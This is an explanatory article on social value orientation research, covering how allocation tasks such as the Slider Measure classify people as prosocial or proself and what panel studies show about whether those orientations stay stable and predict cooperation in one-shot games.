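# Social value orientation: do stable proself and prosocial types predict cooperation in one-shot games?

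## One-shot dilemmas and the idea of proself and prosocial people

Social value orientation (SVO) is how a person weighs their own payoff against another person's. Psychologists measure it with allocation tasks, in which people choose how to split money or points between themselves and a passive recipient, and usually sort people into two broad types. Prosocial people prefer high joint payoffs, equal payoffs, or both. Proself people maximise either their own payoff or their lead over the other person. The idea dates from the 1960s, and *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the most widely studied personality construct in research on cooperation.

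In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. Van Vugt, Meertens and Van Lange (1995) studied an everyday example, commuting, in *Car Versus Public Transportation?*. Driving may be more convenient for each commuter whatever the others do, but if everyone drives, they all breathe the exhaust. Many psychologists hold that a person's type helps predict whether they will cooperate, even in a single encounter with a stranger. Some disagree, including the mathematician Capraro (2013), who objects in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that cooperation rates change with the payoffs.

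### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below, in US cents, come from an example that Capraro works through.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 15, B gets 15 | A gets 0, B gets 20 |
| **A defects** | A gets 20, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

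These payoffs are labeled T, R, P and S. T, for temptation, is what a player gets by defecting on a cooperator (20 cents). R, for reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate (15 cents), and P, for punishment, is what each gets when both defect (5 cents). S, for the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating with a defector (0 cents). A game of this form is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

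Suppose A cares only about A's own money. If B cooperates, A gets 20 cents by defecting and 15 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 5 cents by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays 5 cents more in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. B faces the same payoffs, so if B also cares only about B's own money, both players defect and get 5 cents each, when they could have had 15 each by cooperating.

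Some prisoner's dilemmas set own and joint interest further apart than others, and the K index puts a number on this:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

The numerator is what each player gains when the pair moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. For the table above, K is (15 − 5) / (20 − 0), or 0.5. If T rises to 25 cents and the other payoffs stay the same, K falls to 0.4, and the lower value means a sharper conflict. K always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the currency, which makes it useful for comparing experiments. But games with the same K can give players different incentives to defect. With T = 20, R = 19, P = 9 and S = 0, K is again 0.5, but a player now gains only 1 cent by defecting against a cooperator and 9 cents by defecting against a defector. People who defect in that game are more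 likely to be protecting themselves than trying to earn extra money.

The public goods game extends the conflict to groups. Each of N players receives an endowment y and decides how much of it, x, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. Player i ends up with

y − xᵢ + α(x₁ + … + x_N)

where α, the marginal return, is what each player receives for every unit in the pool. It has to lie between 1/N and 1. Because α is below 1, a contributor gets back less than they put in; because it is above 1/N, the group as a whole gets back more. Take four players with 10 euros each and an experimenter who doubles the pool, so that α is 0.5. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with 20 euros, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A lone contributor leaves with 5 while the other three have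 15. Contributing nothing is the dominant choice for a player who cares only about their own money, just as defecting is in the two-person game.

### Why researchers have people play only once

Both games can also be played repeatedly, which can give even a thoroughly selfish player good reason to cooperate. Suppose that in each round B copies A's previous move. If A defects, A gains 5 extra cents in that round but loses at least 10 in the next, when B defects in return. Cooperation here is therefore weak evidence that A cares what B gets.

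In a one-shot game, two people play together only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round. If the players are also anonymous, A's choice cannot affect A's reputation, since nobody can connect the two afterwards. People still cooperate in such games. Capraro cites an experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, that used exactly the payoffs in the table. The cooperation rate was 58 per cent in one treatment and 65 per cent in another that presented the same game differently. Retaliation and reputation cannot explain these rates. Some players may have misread the payoffs or carried over habits from ordinary life, where most encounters repeat. But an obvious possible explanation is that many of them put some value on the other person's money.

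### From game choices to motives

Traditional game theory excluded that explanation because theorists assumed that players maximise their own payoff and are indifferent to everyone else's. Murphy and Ackermann, in *Social Value Orientation* (2014), call this the postulate of narrow self-interest and judge it precise, powerful and "often simply wrong". SVO researchers still assume that people maximise something, but they allow what is maximised to vary from person to person. The sociologists Lewis and Willer observe that SVO researchers replace the economist's single rational actor with three: the individualist, the prosocial and the competitor.

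Different motives can produce the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects in the game above might want the 20 cents, might want to finish ahead of B, or might have been glad to cooperate but expected B to defect. David Messick and Charles McClintock laid the groundwork for separating these motives in *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games* (1968). They used the decomposed game, an older name for an allocation task, in which one person alone decides what both people get. The other person has no move to make, so the decider doesn't have to consider what they might do.

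A careful choice of options can then separate the remaining motives. Suppose a person can choose either 50 points for each player, or 45 for themselves and 10 for the other. Anyone who takes the second option gives up 5 points only to finish 35 ahead, which a person who wanted only points for themselves would never do.

### Four orientations in one plane

In *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games*, Griesinger and Livingston (1973) represented these motives as directions in a plane. The horizontal axis is one's own payoff and the vertical axis is the other person's, so every possible split is a point. A person's orientation is a direction, and from any set of splits they pick the one that lies furthest in that direction. The direction expresses the relative weight the person puts on the two payoffs. If one unit of their own payoff counts as 1, one unit of the other's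 counts as w, which equals the tangent of the direction's angle from the horizontal axis.

Four directions have names, and the last column of the table applies them to the prisoner's dilemma above, where cooperating costs the cooperator 5 cents and gives the other player 15 cents, whatever the other player does.

| Orientation | What the person maximises | Angle | Weight w | Value of cooperating over defecting |
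|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | The other's payoff | 90° | No finite value, since own payoff counts for nothing | +15 |
| Prosocial | The sum of both payoffs | 45° | 1 | −5 + 15 = +10 |
| Individualist | Own payoff | 0° | 0 | −5 |
| Competitor | Own payoff minus the other's | −45° | −1 | −5 − 15 = −20 |

Many prosocial people want equal payoffs, a motive that cannot be represented as a fixed direction because it makes a person value the other's gains when the other is behind and resent them when the other is ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get the same amount if they make the same choice, so a player who cares only about equality wants to match the other. Whether that player cooperates depends on what they expect the other to do, while the joint-payoff maximiser in the table cooperates regardless.

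Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built a broader theory around the same insight in 1978. As Van Vugt and colleagues explain it, people seldom act on the "given matrix", the payoffs as the experimenter sets them out. They transform it according to their own concerns into an "effective matrix", which predicts their behaviour better. For a prosocial who adds up both players' cents, mutual cooperation is worth 30, mutual defection 10, and either mixed outcome 20. Such a player does better by cooperating whether the other cooperates (30 against 20) or defects (20 against 10), so cooperation is dominant and the player no longer faces a dilemma.

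Van Vugt and colleagues applied this reasoning to their commuters, who chose between car and train in a simulated working week. The researchers led some participants to expect that most other people would drive and others to expect that most would take public transport. They supposed that prosocials would see a problem of pollution, with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and that proselfs would see a problem of traffic, in which the train is the better choice when other people fill the roads. As predicted, prosocials leaned towards public transport when they expected others to use it, and proselfs did so when they expected others to drive. These were hypothetical choices by a few dozen people, but they illustrate how two people can treat the same situation as different games.

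By 1984 researchers were using the four orientations in experiments. *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour* (Liebrand, 1984) recorded participants' motives before they played a game about conserving a shared resource, in groups of 7 in one experiment and 20 in the other. Competitors took the most, individualists took less but still more than average, and cooperators and altruists took the least. This is the order the geometry implies. But the game had many rounds, and the choices in each round changed the payoffs available later, so the result leaves open how well the same motives predict a single anonymous choice.

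### How individualists and competitors became "proself"

Most analyses soon reduced the four orientations to two. Altruists are very rare in these studies. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Wherefore art thou competitors?* that the typical experiment involves strangers and includes nothing, such as another person's suffering, that might prompt altruism. Competitors are also scarce, and Pletzer and colleagues give a figure of about 12 per cent of the population. Of the 56 commuters whom Van Vugt and colleagues recruited, 22 were prosocial, 23 were individualistic, 5 were competitive and 6 fitted no category. The researchers had the same hypotheses for individualists and competitors, so they pooled the two as "proself". Other teams did the same, and the label remained in use.

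Grouping individualists and competitors together as "proself" matters little in the prisoner's dilemma. An individualist loses by cooperating and a competitor loses more, so both should defect. The distinction matters more in other settings. Liebrand's competitors took more than his individualists did, and Liu and colleagues, with data on 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions, found that competitors trust others less than individualists do. For instance, competitors expected fewer people to return a lost wallet. Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the two types separately. "Proself" is best read as a name for people who give the other's payoff little positive weight, whether from indifference or rivalry.

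### Four claims in one phrase

The statement that stable types predict cooperation combines several claims that can be true or false separately. The most modest is that some people give up money to benefit a stranger, while others do not in the same allocation task.

People can differ in social value orientation without falling into distinct types, just as they differ in height without dividing into a tall kind and a short kind. Griesinger and Livingston's plane allows every angle, and a population could in principle spread smoothly from competitor to altruist. A researcher who split such a population down the middle would still get two groups with different averages, so a difference between "prosocials" and "proselfs" does not establish that they are distinct types.

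Types might also be real but temporary. Pletzer and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, treat orientation as a feature of personality, but they note that some recent work looks at how situations can temporarily activate the same motives. If people's orientations changed freely from month to month, a typology could describe a group well on the day of the test and still be useless for predicting what each person would do a year later.

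To predict cooperation in a game played in the same session as the allocation task, a person's orientation need only last for that session. It need not come in types, since a continuous score can predict as well as a category can. But the weight a person gives to the other's payoff when deciding alone must also govern their choice when the other person has a move, and expectations and payoffs can both interfere with that. Researchers usually report the strength of the link as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in orientation account statistically for about 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the variation in cooperation. If half the players were prosocial and half of all players cooperated, that correlation would mean that 65 per cent of the prosocials and 35 per cent of the proselfs cooperated.

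## How allocation tasks sort people into types

Most researchers measure orientation with the Triple Dominance Measure, the Ring Measure or the Slider Measure. All three are allocation tasks, but they differ in the splits they offer and in how researchers turn choices into a label. These differences affect how many people count as prosocial, and even whether a population appears to contain separate types.

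### The Triple Dominance Measure

Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*, used nine items, each with three possible splits. This is one of them, in points:

| Split (self / other) | Joint payoff | Lead over the other | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 / 480 | 960 | 0 | Prosocial |
| 540 / 280 | 820 | 260 | Individualist |
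| 480 / 80 | 560 | 400 | Competitor |

Each split best suits a different orientation. The even split has both the highest joint payoff and the smallest gap, so a researcher can't tell from that choice whether a person wanted a larger total or a more equal split. The other eight items repeat the pattern with slightly different numbers. Participants read that they did not know the other person and would never knowingly meet them, and they had to imagine that the points had value for both.

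A person gets a label by choosing the same kind of split at least six times out of nine. Of 573 people whom Van Lange and colleagues recruited around a campus in Amsterdam, 248 qualified as prosocial, 164 as individualists and 46 as competitors. The other 115, or 20 per cent, fell short of six and got no label. The rule screens out most careless answers, because a person who picks at random has only about a 13 per cent chance of reaching six for any of the three orientations. But it also excludes people whose preferences are mixed, such as Liu and colleagues' example of someone who makes five prosocial choices and four individualistic ones.

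The numbers in the items also determine how much a person has to care about the other to count as prosocial. In the item above, choosing 480/480 over 540/280 means the chooser loses 60 points and the other person gains 200. Someone who maximises their own payoff plus w times the other's will choose 480/480 if w is above 60/200, or 0.3. This threshold varies from 0.24 to 0.37 across the nine items. Under the six-of-nine rule, someone who consistently weighs payoffs this way counts as prosocial if they value a stranger's point at more than 0.3 of their own.

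### The Ring Measure

The Ring Measure, which goes back to Liebrand's 1984 experiment, uses 24 evenly spaced points on a circle in Griesinger and Livingston's plane. Participants make 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points. Because the circle surrounds zero, many of the payoffs are losses.

*Ring Measure of Social Values*, an entry in a directory of research scales, includes a sample item that offers a choice between $14.50 for oneself with a loss of $3.90 for the other person, and $13.00 for oneself with a loss of $7.00 for the other. The $7.00 is probably a misprint for $7.50, which would put both options on a circle with a radius of $15. Anyone who takes the second option gives up $1.50 to make the other person lose more, as a competitor would.

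To score the answers, a researcher adds up what the participant kept and, separately, what they gave to or took from the other person. The two totals define an arrow from the centre of the circle. The SVO angle is the arrow's direction, measured from the horizontal axis as before.

The length of the arrow shows how consistent the choices were. A perfectly consistent individualist takes the point furthest to the right in both of the pairs that include it, never takes the point opposite, and takes every other point once. Evenly spaced points on a circle cancel out when added, so these choices add up to an arrow that points straight to the right and is twice as long as the radius, or $30 in this example. Random choices mostly cancel and leave a short arrow. Researchers often drop participants whose arrow is less than 60 per cent of the full length, according to *Instruments*, a guide to research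 on social dilemmas.

### The Slider Measure

In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) designed a short task to give almost everyone a meaningful score. They began with four splits, one for each orientation: 50 for oneself and 100 for the other (altruist), 85/85 (prosocial), 100/50 (individualist) and 85/15 (competitor). Six straight lines connect these splits on a graph, and each line became an item. Participants mark their preferred split anywhere along the line or, in a common version, choose from nine splits spaced along it.

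| Item | One end (self / other) | Other end (self / other) | Orientations at the ends | What an individualist picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | Prosocial, competitor | Indifferent |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | Competitor, individualist | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | Altruist, prosocial | 85 / 85 |
| 4 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | Altruist, competitor | 85 / 15 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | Individualist, altruist | 100 / 50 |
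| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | Individualist, prosocial | 100 / 50 |

The score uses the average payoff to oneself and the average payoff to the other across the six items:

SVO angle = arctan [(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

Subtracting 50 is necessary because the four starting points lie on a circle centred on 50/50.

A pure individualist keeps 85, 100, 85, 85, 100 and 100 points, an average of 92.5. They keep 85 in item 1 whatever they choose. If they also give the other person 85 in that item, the other person gets 85, 50, 85, 15, 50 and 50, an average of 55.83. Subtracting 50 from each average gives an angle of arctan (5.83 / 42.5), or 7.82 degrees. If the individualist gives the other person only 15 in item 1, the other person's average drops to 44.17 and the angle becomes −7.82 degrees. Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy (2018) point out in *Playing a Game or Making a Decision?*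 that self-interest does not produce a score of exactly zero because of the design of item 1.

Murphy and colleagues scored the other ideal types in the same way. A perfect competitor gets −16.26 degrees and a perfect altruist 61.39. A prosocial who maximises the joint payoff gets between 37.09 and 52.91, because every split in item 5 adds up to 150 and this person is indifferent among them. The cut-offs lie halfway between neighbouring types:

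- competitors score below −12.04;
- individualists score between −12.04 and 22.45;
- prosocials score between 22.45 and 57.15;
- altruists score above 57.15.

The border at 22.45, for example, is midway between the individualist's 7.82 and the prosocial's 37.09. The cut-offs are not round numbers because the six lines cover only part of the circle, mostly the part where both people do well.

Prosocials who want equal payoffs score 37.48 degrees, almost the same as some who want the highest joint payoff. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to tell the two groups apart. One item offers a range of splits, from 100 points for the chooser and 50 for the other person to 70 for the chooser and 100 for the other person. Someone who wants equality picks about 81 points each, for a total of 162.5, while someone who wants the highest total picks the 70/100 split, which adds up to 170 but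 leaves them 30 points behind.

Researchers measure how far a participant's choices are, on average, from the most equal splits and from the splits with the highest total. They divide the distance from equality by the sum of the two distances, which gives an index from 0 (pure equality) to 1 (pure joint gain). Murphy and colleagues calculated this index for 79 consistently prosocial people. Pure joint gain was the most common result, at 29 per cent, but scores varied widely. They describe 54 per cent as closer to equality and 45 per cent as closer to joint gain. These figures are hard to reconcile with their reported median of 0.571, which would put more than half of the group closer to joint gain. Either way, the prosocial type includes two sizeable groups with different aims.

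### How a smooth spread of weights becomes two peaks

Murphy and colleagues argue that orientation is a matter of degree, and they designed the Slider Measure to capture fine differences. But it captures very few differences among people of one simple kind. The calculation that follows is not theirs, but it uses only their endpoints and formula.

Suppose again that a person maximises their own payoff plus w times the other's. On a straight line of splits, they always prefer one end or the other. In item 6, moving from 100/50 to 85/85 costs them 15 points and gives the other person 35, so they switch ends if w is above 15/35, or 0.43. In item 4, moving from 85/15 to 50/100 costs them 35 points and gives the other person 85, so the switching weight is 0.41. The remaining switching weights are 0 for item 1, −0.43 for item 2, 2.33 for item 3 and 1 for item 5. The person's score can change only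 when w crosses one of these six values, so there are seven possible scores.

| Weight w | SVO angle | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.26° | Competitor |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.82° | Individualist |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.82° | Individualist |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.61° | Prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.09° | Prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.91° | Prosocial |
| Above 2.33 | 61.39° | Altruist |

Someone who values a stranger's dollar at 2 cents gets the same score as someone who values it at 40 cents, and valuing it at 45 cents gives the same score as valuing it at 95. But the scores for 40 and 45 cents are almost 30 degrees apart.

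If a population's weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no distinct types, about 41 per cent of people would score 7.82 degrees, 57 per cent would score 37.09 degrees, and the remaining 2 per cent would fall in between. A chart of their scores would show two tall spikes.

In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) gave the Slider Measure to American workers on Mechanical Turk in six waves between 2015 and 2019. The average angle was 23.86 degrees, but the scores had two peaks, near 10 and 35 degrees. Frei and colleagues read the peaks as groups of people with almost perfectly individualistic or almost perfectly prosocial preferences. They may be right, but the peaks are close to where the calculation puts them for a population with no types, so they don't show whether there are two types.

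The calculation does not describe everyone, either. In the 2011 data, 7.82 degrees was the most common score, but many people scored between the ideal values. A person who maximises a weighted sum chooses one end of a line unless every split on it is equally good. People who choose a split partway along may want equality, be compromising between two motives, or be answering carelessly.

The Ring Measure would in principle be a fairer test. Its points are 15 degrees apart around a full circle, so consistent people with weights between 0 and 1 would score 0, 15, 30 or 45 degrees instead of falling into two clumps. But its scores are noisier. Only 55 per cent of participants passed Murphy and colleagues' check for internal consistency on the Ring Measure, compared with 98 per cent of the same people on the Slider Measure.

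### How many people of each type?

Murphy and colleagues gave all three instruments to 56 people at a European university, in three sessions a week apart, and paid out some of the choices in cash. On average across instruments and sessions, about 59 per cent were prosocial and 35 per cent individualist. Competitors and unclassifiable people made up a few per cent each.

These shares vary with the sample. *Instruments* cites a review by Au and Kwong in which 46 per cent of people were cooperators, 38 per cent individualists and 12 per cent competitors. Van Lange and colleagues gave a six-item version of the Triple Dominance Measure to 1,728 people who were broadly representative of Dutch adults. Among those they could classify, 71 per cent were prosocial, 21 per cent individualist and 7.5 per cent competitive. The share of prosocials rose from 56 per cent of those under 30 to 82 per cent of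 those aged 60 and over. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so this trend could reflect differences between generations as well as the effect of ageing. It still suggests that student samples, on which much of this literature rests, contain a larger share of proselfs than the general population.

The share of people classed as competitors also varies by country. In the data that Liu and colleagues analysed, mostly from students, it ranged from 3.3 per cent in Sweden to 31 per cent in South Africa on the Triple Dominance Measure.

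### How often the instruments agree

In the 2011 study, the Triple Dominance and Ring Measures put the same person in the same category 67 per cent of the time. Agreement was 74 per cent between the Triple Dominance and Slider Measures and 75 per cent between the Ring and Slider Measures. Liu and colleagues found 69.6 per cent agreement between the Triple Dominance and Slider Measures among 6,672 people classified by both. The two measures assigned different types to about three people in ten, but agreement was well above the 44 per cent or so expected from two unrelated measures with the same shares of each type.

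Some of the disagreement between instruments arises because people do not always get the same label when they take the same instrument twice. Liu and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency alone would limit agreement to roughly 80 per cent.

Competitors account for more than a third of the mismatches. Of the 913 people classified as competitors by the Triple Dominance Measure, the Slider Measure classified 532 as individualists, 215 as prosocials, and only 166 as competitors. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the items. All nine Triple Dominance items contain a separate competitive option, while only items 1 and 2 of the Slider Measure distinguish a competitor's best choice from an individualist's.

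The cutoff between individualists and competitors also differs between measures. A consistent person counts as a competitor on the Triple Dominance Measure if w is below −0.3, but on the Slider Measure only if it is below −0.43. Someone who mildly dislikes a stranger's gain, with w between −0.43 and −0.3, is therefore a competitor on the Triple Dominance Measure and an individualist on the Slider Measure.

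The border between individualist and prosocial also differs, at 0.3 on the Triple Dominance Measure and 0.41 on the Slider Measure. If this were the main reason for the remaining disagreement, most people who changed type would be prosocial on the Triple Dominance Measure and individualist on the Slider Measure. Liu and colleagues found 647 people who fit this pattern and 606 who showed the reverse. Such similar numbers look more like noise, perhaps from people whose weights are close to the border.

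The instruments also classify careless participants differently. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, found that the Slider Measure classified the vast majority of random answers as cooperative or individualistic, and few as altruistic or competitive. This is because someone who marks the middle of every line keeps 80 points on average and gives 62.5, which produces an angle of 22.62 degrees. That angle is almost exactly on the border between individualist and prosocial, so random answers tend to fall on one side or the other of it. On the Triple Dominance Measure, most of the same people would have no type. The Slider Measure's ability to classify everyone is therefore a drawback as well as an advantage, and researchers who use it need to check whether each person's choices are consistent. In the data of Liu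 and colleagues, about 10 per cent of participants failed such a check.

The way an experimenter sets up the task can change a person's score even when the splits are the same. Greiff and colleagues had 192 people make Slider choices under four arrangements. In one, participants knew that they alone would decide. In another, each participant both decided for someone else and received money from another decider. A third presented the same payoffs as a two-person game. The average angle stayed between about 16 and 20 degrees, but only 37 people had scores that stayed within 5 degrees across all four arrangements, so the share of prosocials in a group can look steady while many individuals' scores change.

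### A score or a category?

Murphy and colleagues advise against reducing the angle to a category. A cut-off at 22.45 degrees separates someone who scores 22 from someone who scores 23, but gives the same label to people who score 23 and 57. Categorizing scores this way loses information, so researchers need more participants to detect the same effect.

Liu and colleagues' data support this advice. They used orientation to predict trust, expectations about the return of a lost wallet, and social mindfulness, which they measured by whether people leave the next person a choice (for example, by taking one of three identical caps instead of the only orange one). The Slider angle fitted all four outcomes better than the Slider's own categories did. It scored 15 to 132 points lower on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit for which lower is better, and statisticians usually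 regard a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence. People in the same category evidently differ in ways that help predict these outcomes, even if the Slider captures only some of those differences.

A single angle also has a weakness, because it places all motives on one scale. People who want equality and people who want the highest joint payoff can have nearly identical scores, but they would act differently in a dilemma if they expected the other player to defect. Categories can separate such motives if researchers choose the right ones.

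Other evidence suggests that people do cluster. In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) used a statistical method that looks for groups without fixing their number in advance. They found the same three groups in four data sets: people averse to inequality, altruistic people and mostly selfish people. A person's group predicted their new choices as well as a model that allowed everyone to differ. According to Liu and colleagues, the task's sliders covered a fuller range of orientations than those of Murphy and colleagues, so the items themselves are less likely to have created the groups.

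*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* also reports three types with clear and stable membership, and little or no gain in prediction from estimating each person's preferences separately. But its types are different. People in the first put substantial weight on others' payoffs, people in the second put considerably less, and people in the third resent being behind but are otherwise selfish. The first two types differ in degree, as they would if the method had divided a continuum. Types can also predict as well as individual estimates when people differ smoothly, because an estimate based on one person's choices contains a lot of error, which averaging over a group reduces. Similar predictive accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for types than it may seem.

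Neither set of types matches the traditional one. Fehr and colleagues found no group of competitors, possibly because their participants were Swiss. Liu and colleagues found few competitors in Switzerland and suggest repeating the study in a country with more of them.

Frei and colleagues offer another argument for a real divide. People's choices were more consistent over the years on sliders that measure whether they consider the other person's payoff at all than on sliders that measure only how far they go, such as prosocial against altruist. Frei and colleagues infer that the decision to consider others is a stable tendency and that its exact form depends more on the situation. But the sliders themselves could also explain the pattern. The switching weight is 2.33 on the prosocial–altruist slider and −0.43 on the individualist–competitor slider. Few people have weights near either value,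 so most should choose the same end of each slider. The remaining differences may be largely error, which would not persist from year to year.

Current evidence suggests that the weight people give to others varies by degree, perhaps with some clustering, and that people who give the same weight can have different motives. "Prosocial" and "proself" are convenient labels for scores on either side of a cutoff that depends on the instrument. Many people may score close to that cutoff. A consistent person whose weight rose from 0.40 to 0.44 would go from 7.82 to 37.09 degrees on the Slider Measure and be reclassified from proself to prosocial, although their feelings about other people had barely changed.

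## Panel studies: do people keep their orientation?

To find out whether people keep their orientation, researchers give them the same task twice and correlate the scores. This test-retest correlation is high if people keep their places relative to one another. A low correlation may mean that people changed or that the task measured them imprecisely. The length of the interval helps to separate these explanations, because careless answers lower the correlation as much after an hour as after four years, whereas real changes take time to build up.

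### Retests after weeks and months

Murphy and colleagues gave each of their three instruments twice, and between 44 and 46 people completed both sessions. Slider angles measured a week apart correlated at 0.915. Ring angles correlated at 0.599, but those sessions were two weeks apart. The Triple Dominance Measure put 70 per cent of people in the same category after a week, compared with 89 per cent for the Slider. This gap arises mostly because ten people got no Triple Dominance label in the first session and nine of them got one in the second. Of the 35 people who got a label both times, 31 kept the same one, which is also 89 per cent.

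Other teams have found lower correlations for the Slider. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) cite a correlation of 0.72 among 124 people who repeated the task after about an hour. Few people can have changed how much they care about strangers in that time, so most of the gap between 0.72 and a perfect correlation is probably measurement error. They also cite a one-week study by Reyna and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.75 among 155 students paid only for attending, but 0.35 among 62 people who made their choices for money. Payment alone is unlikely to explain the lower figure, since Murphy and colleagues also paid out some choices.

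In an earlier study, *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, Bakker and Dijkstra retested students after three months. About 78 per cent stayed in the same Slider category. Later papers give different figures for the correlation between the two tests. Frei and colleagues report 0.698 among 89 people, while Bakker and Dijkstra, writing with de Matos Fernandes, report 0.60 among 86.

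De Matos Fernandes and colleagues (2022) followed 495 members of a representative Dutch panel, who answered the Slider with hypothetical points every month from January to June 2021. Scores from January and June correlated at 0.66. Correlations between neighbouring months rose from 0.75 at the start to 0.84 at the end, possibly because people became used to the task or remembered their answers, or because less careful participants left. The researchers excluded about 14 per cent of responses as inconsistent, which probably raised all of these correlations.

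On average, 12 per cent of the Dutch participants switched between prosocial and proself from one month to the next. People near the cutoff of 22.45 degrees were more likely to switch, as expected if each person's score varies a little around a steady value. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues conclude that orientation is stable enough to count as a personality trait, but they advise against using categories to study it.

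### Four years on Mechanical Turk

Frei and colleagues followed their Mechanical Turk workers for much longer. Of the 1,009 people in the first wave, 397 took part in the last, four years later. Participants made their Slider choices for real money.

| Time since first wave | Correlation with first angle | People in a different category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.79 | 13.7% |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 19.9% |
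| 1 year | 0.66 | 20.5% |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 20.6% |
| 4 years | 0.58 | 22.2% |

The correlation fell by 0.12 between the first week and the sixth month, but by only 0.09 over the next three and a half years. If it had kept falling at the same proportional rate as in the first six months, it would have been about 0.2 after four years. The slowdown suggests that a large part of what the Slider measures lasts for years, while a smaller part fades within months.

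We can roughly correct for measurement error by assuming that nobody's orientation changed in the first week and dividing the later correlations by 0.79. This gives about 0.81 over two years and 0.73 over four. The true values are probably somewhat lower, because the correction assumes that the task is equally precise in every wave, whereas answers became more consistent later on, as in the Dutch panel. The fifth and sixth waves, also two years apart, correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the first and fifth.

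Switching between categories was about three-fifths as common after one week as after four years. Some people must have changed their orientation over the four years, but many of those who switched had probably just given slightly different answers on two days.

### Why single games are less stable

Frei and colleagues also gave their participants a short personality questionnaire, questions about altruistic acts in the past year, and two games. In the dictator game, one person divides 100 points with a passive recipient. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were T = 100, R = 60, P = 20 and S = 0.

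| Measure | Correlation over 2 years | Correlation over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (two questions) | 0.79 (1.5 years) | 0.74 (3.5 years) |
| Reported altruistic acts (14 questions) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Slider Measure (six choices) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Dictator game (one choice) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (one choice) | 0.33 | 0.29 |

If half the players cooperated on each occasion, a correlation of 0.33 would mean that about 67 per cent made the same choice both times, compared with 50 per cent if the two choices were unrelated. This instability limits how well any measure of orientation can predict the choice.

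The Slider has an advantage over the games because it combines six choices, so some of the errors cancel out. The two-year correlations for the individual sliders averaged 0.46, almost the same as for the dictator game. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is less stable than either, perhaps because it also depends on what a player expects the other to do, and expectations can change while orientation stays the same.

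The correlation between people's earlier and later choices in the dictator game was no lower after four years than after two. If their generosity had been changing steadily, the correlation should have been lower after four years. Much of the instability in single games therefore looks like noise.

The questionnaire measured agreeableness with only two questions, whether people were generally trusting and whether they tended to find fault with others, so averaging cannot explain why agreeableness was steadier than the Slider. People can answer such questions from a settled view of themselves, without weighing any particular sum of money. Longer personality scales also tend to be steadier than the Slider. Frei and colleagues cite a four-year correlation of 0.68 for a full agreeableness scale and a two-year correlation of 0.80 for a scale of honesty and humility.

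*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reports a similar contrast in rural Paraguay. Over several years, villagers' answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but their choices in games were only weakly correlated over time. The villagers had a median of five years of schooling, and Chuang and Schechter suspect that many found the games hard to follow. They also reviewed earlier retests of social games and found correlations from −0.15 to 0.69, with the extremes coming from samples of 40 people or fewer. In the largest study, which tracked 196 Vietnamese participants' contributions to a public good over six years, the correlations were between 0.12 and 0.28.

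### Whether people care and how much

Frei and colleagues found that people are steadier in whether they consider the other person at all than in how far they go. They based this on separate correlations for the six sliders over four years. The four sliders that test whether people consider the other person had correlations between 0.45 and 0.55. The correlation was only 0.24 for the altruist–prosocial slider, on which both ends are generous, and 0.31 for the individualist–competitor slider.

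The two groups of sliders differed less over two years, with correlations of 0.43 for the prosocial–competitor slider and 0.38 for the altruist–prosocial slider. The sliders' design may also cause some of the difference, as the previous section explained.

Economists have found a similar pattern with other tasks, in work that Fehr and Charness review in their *Online Appendix for Social Preferences*. Fehr, Epper and Senn classified 415 people in Switzerland as altruistic, averse to inequality or selfish, and retested them three years later. In the retest, 68 per cent were in the same group as before. Of those first classified as altruistic or averse to inequality, 89 per cent were in one of those two groups at the retest, compared with 40 per cent of those first classified as selfish. This gap is good evidence that concern for others lasts, even when its form changes.

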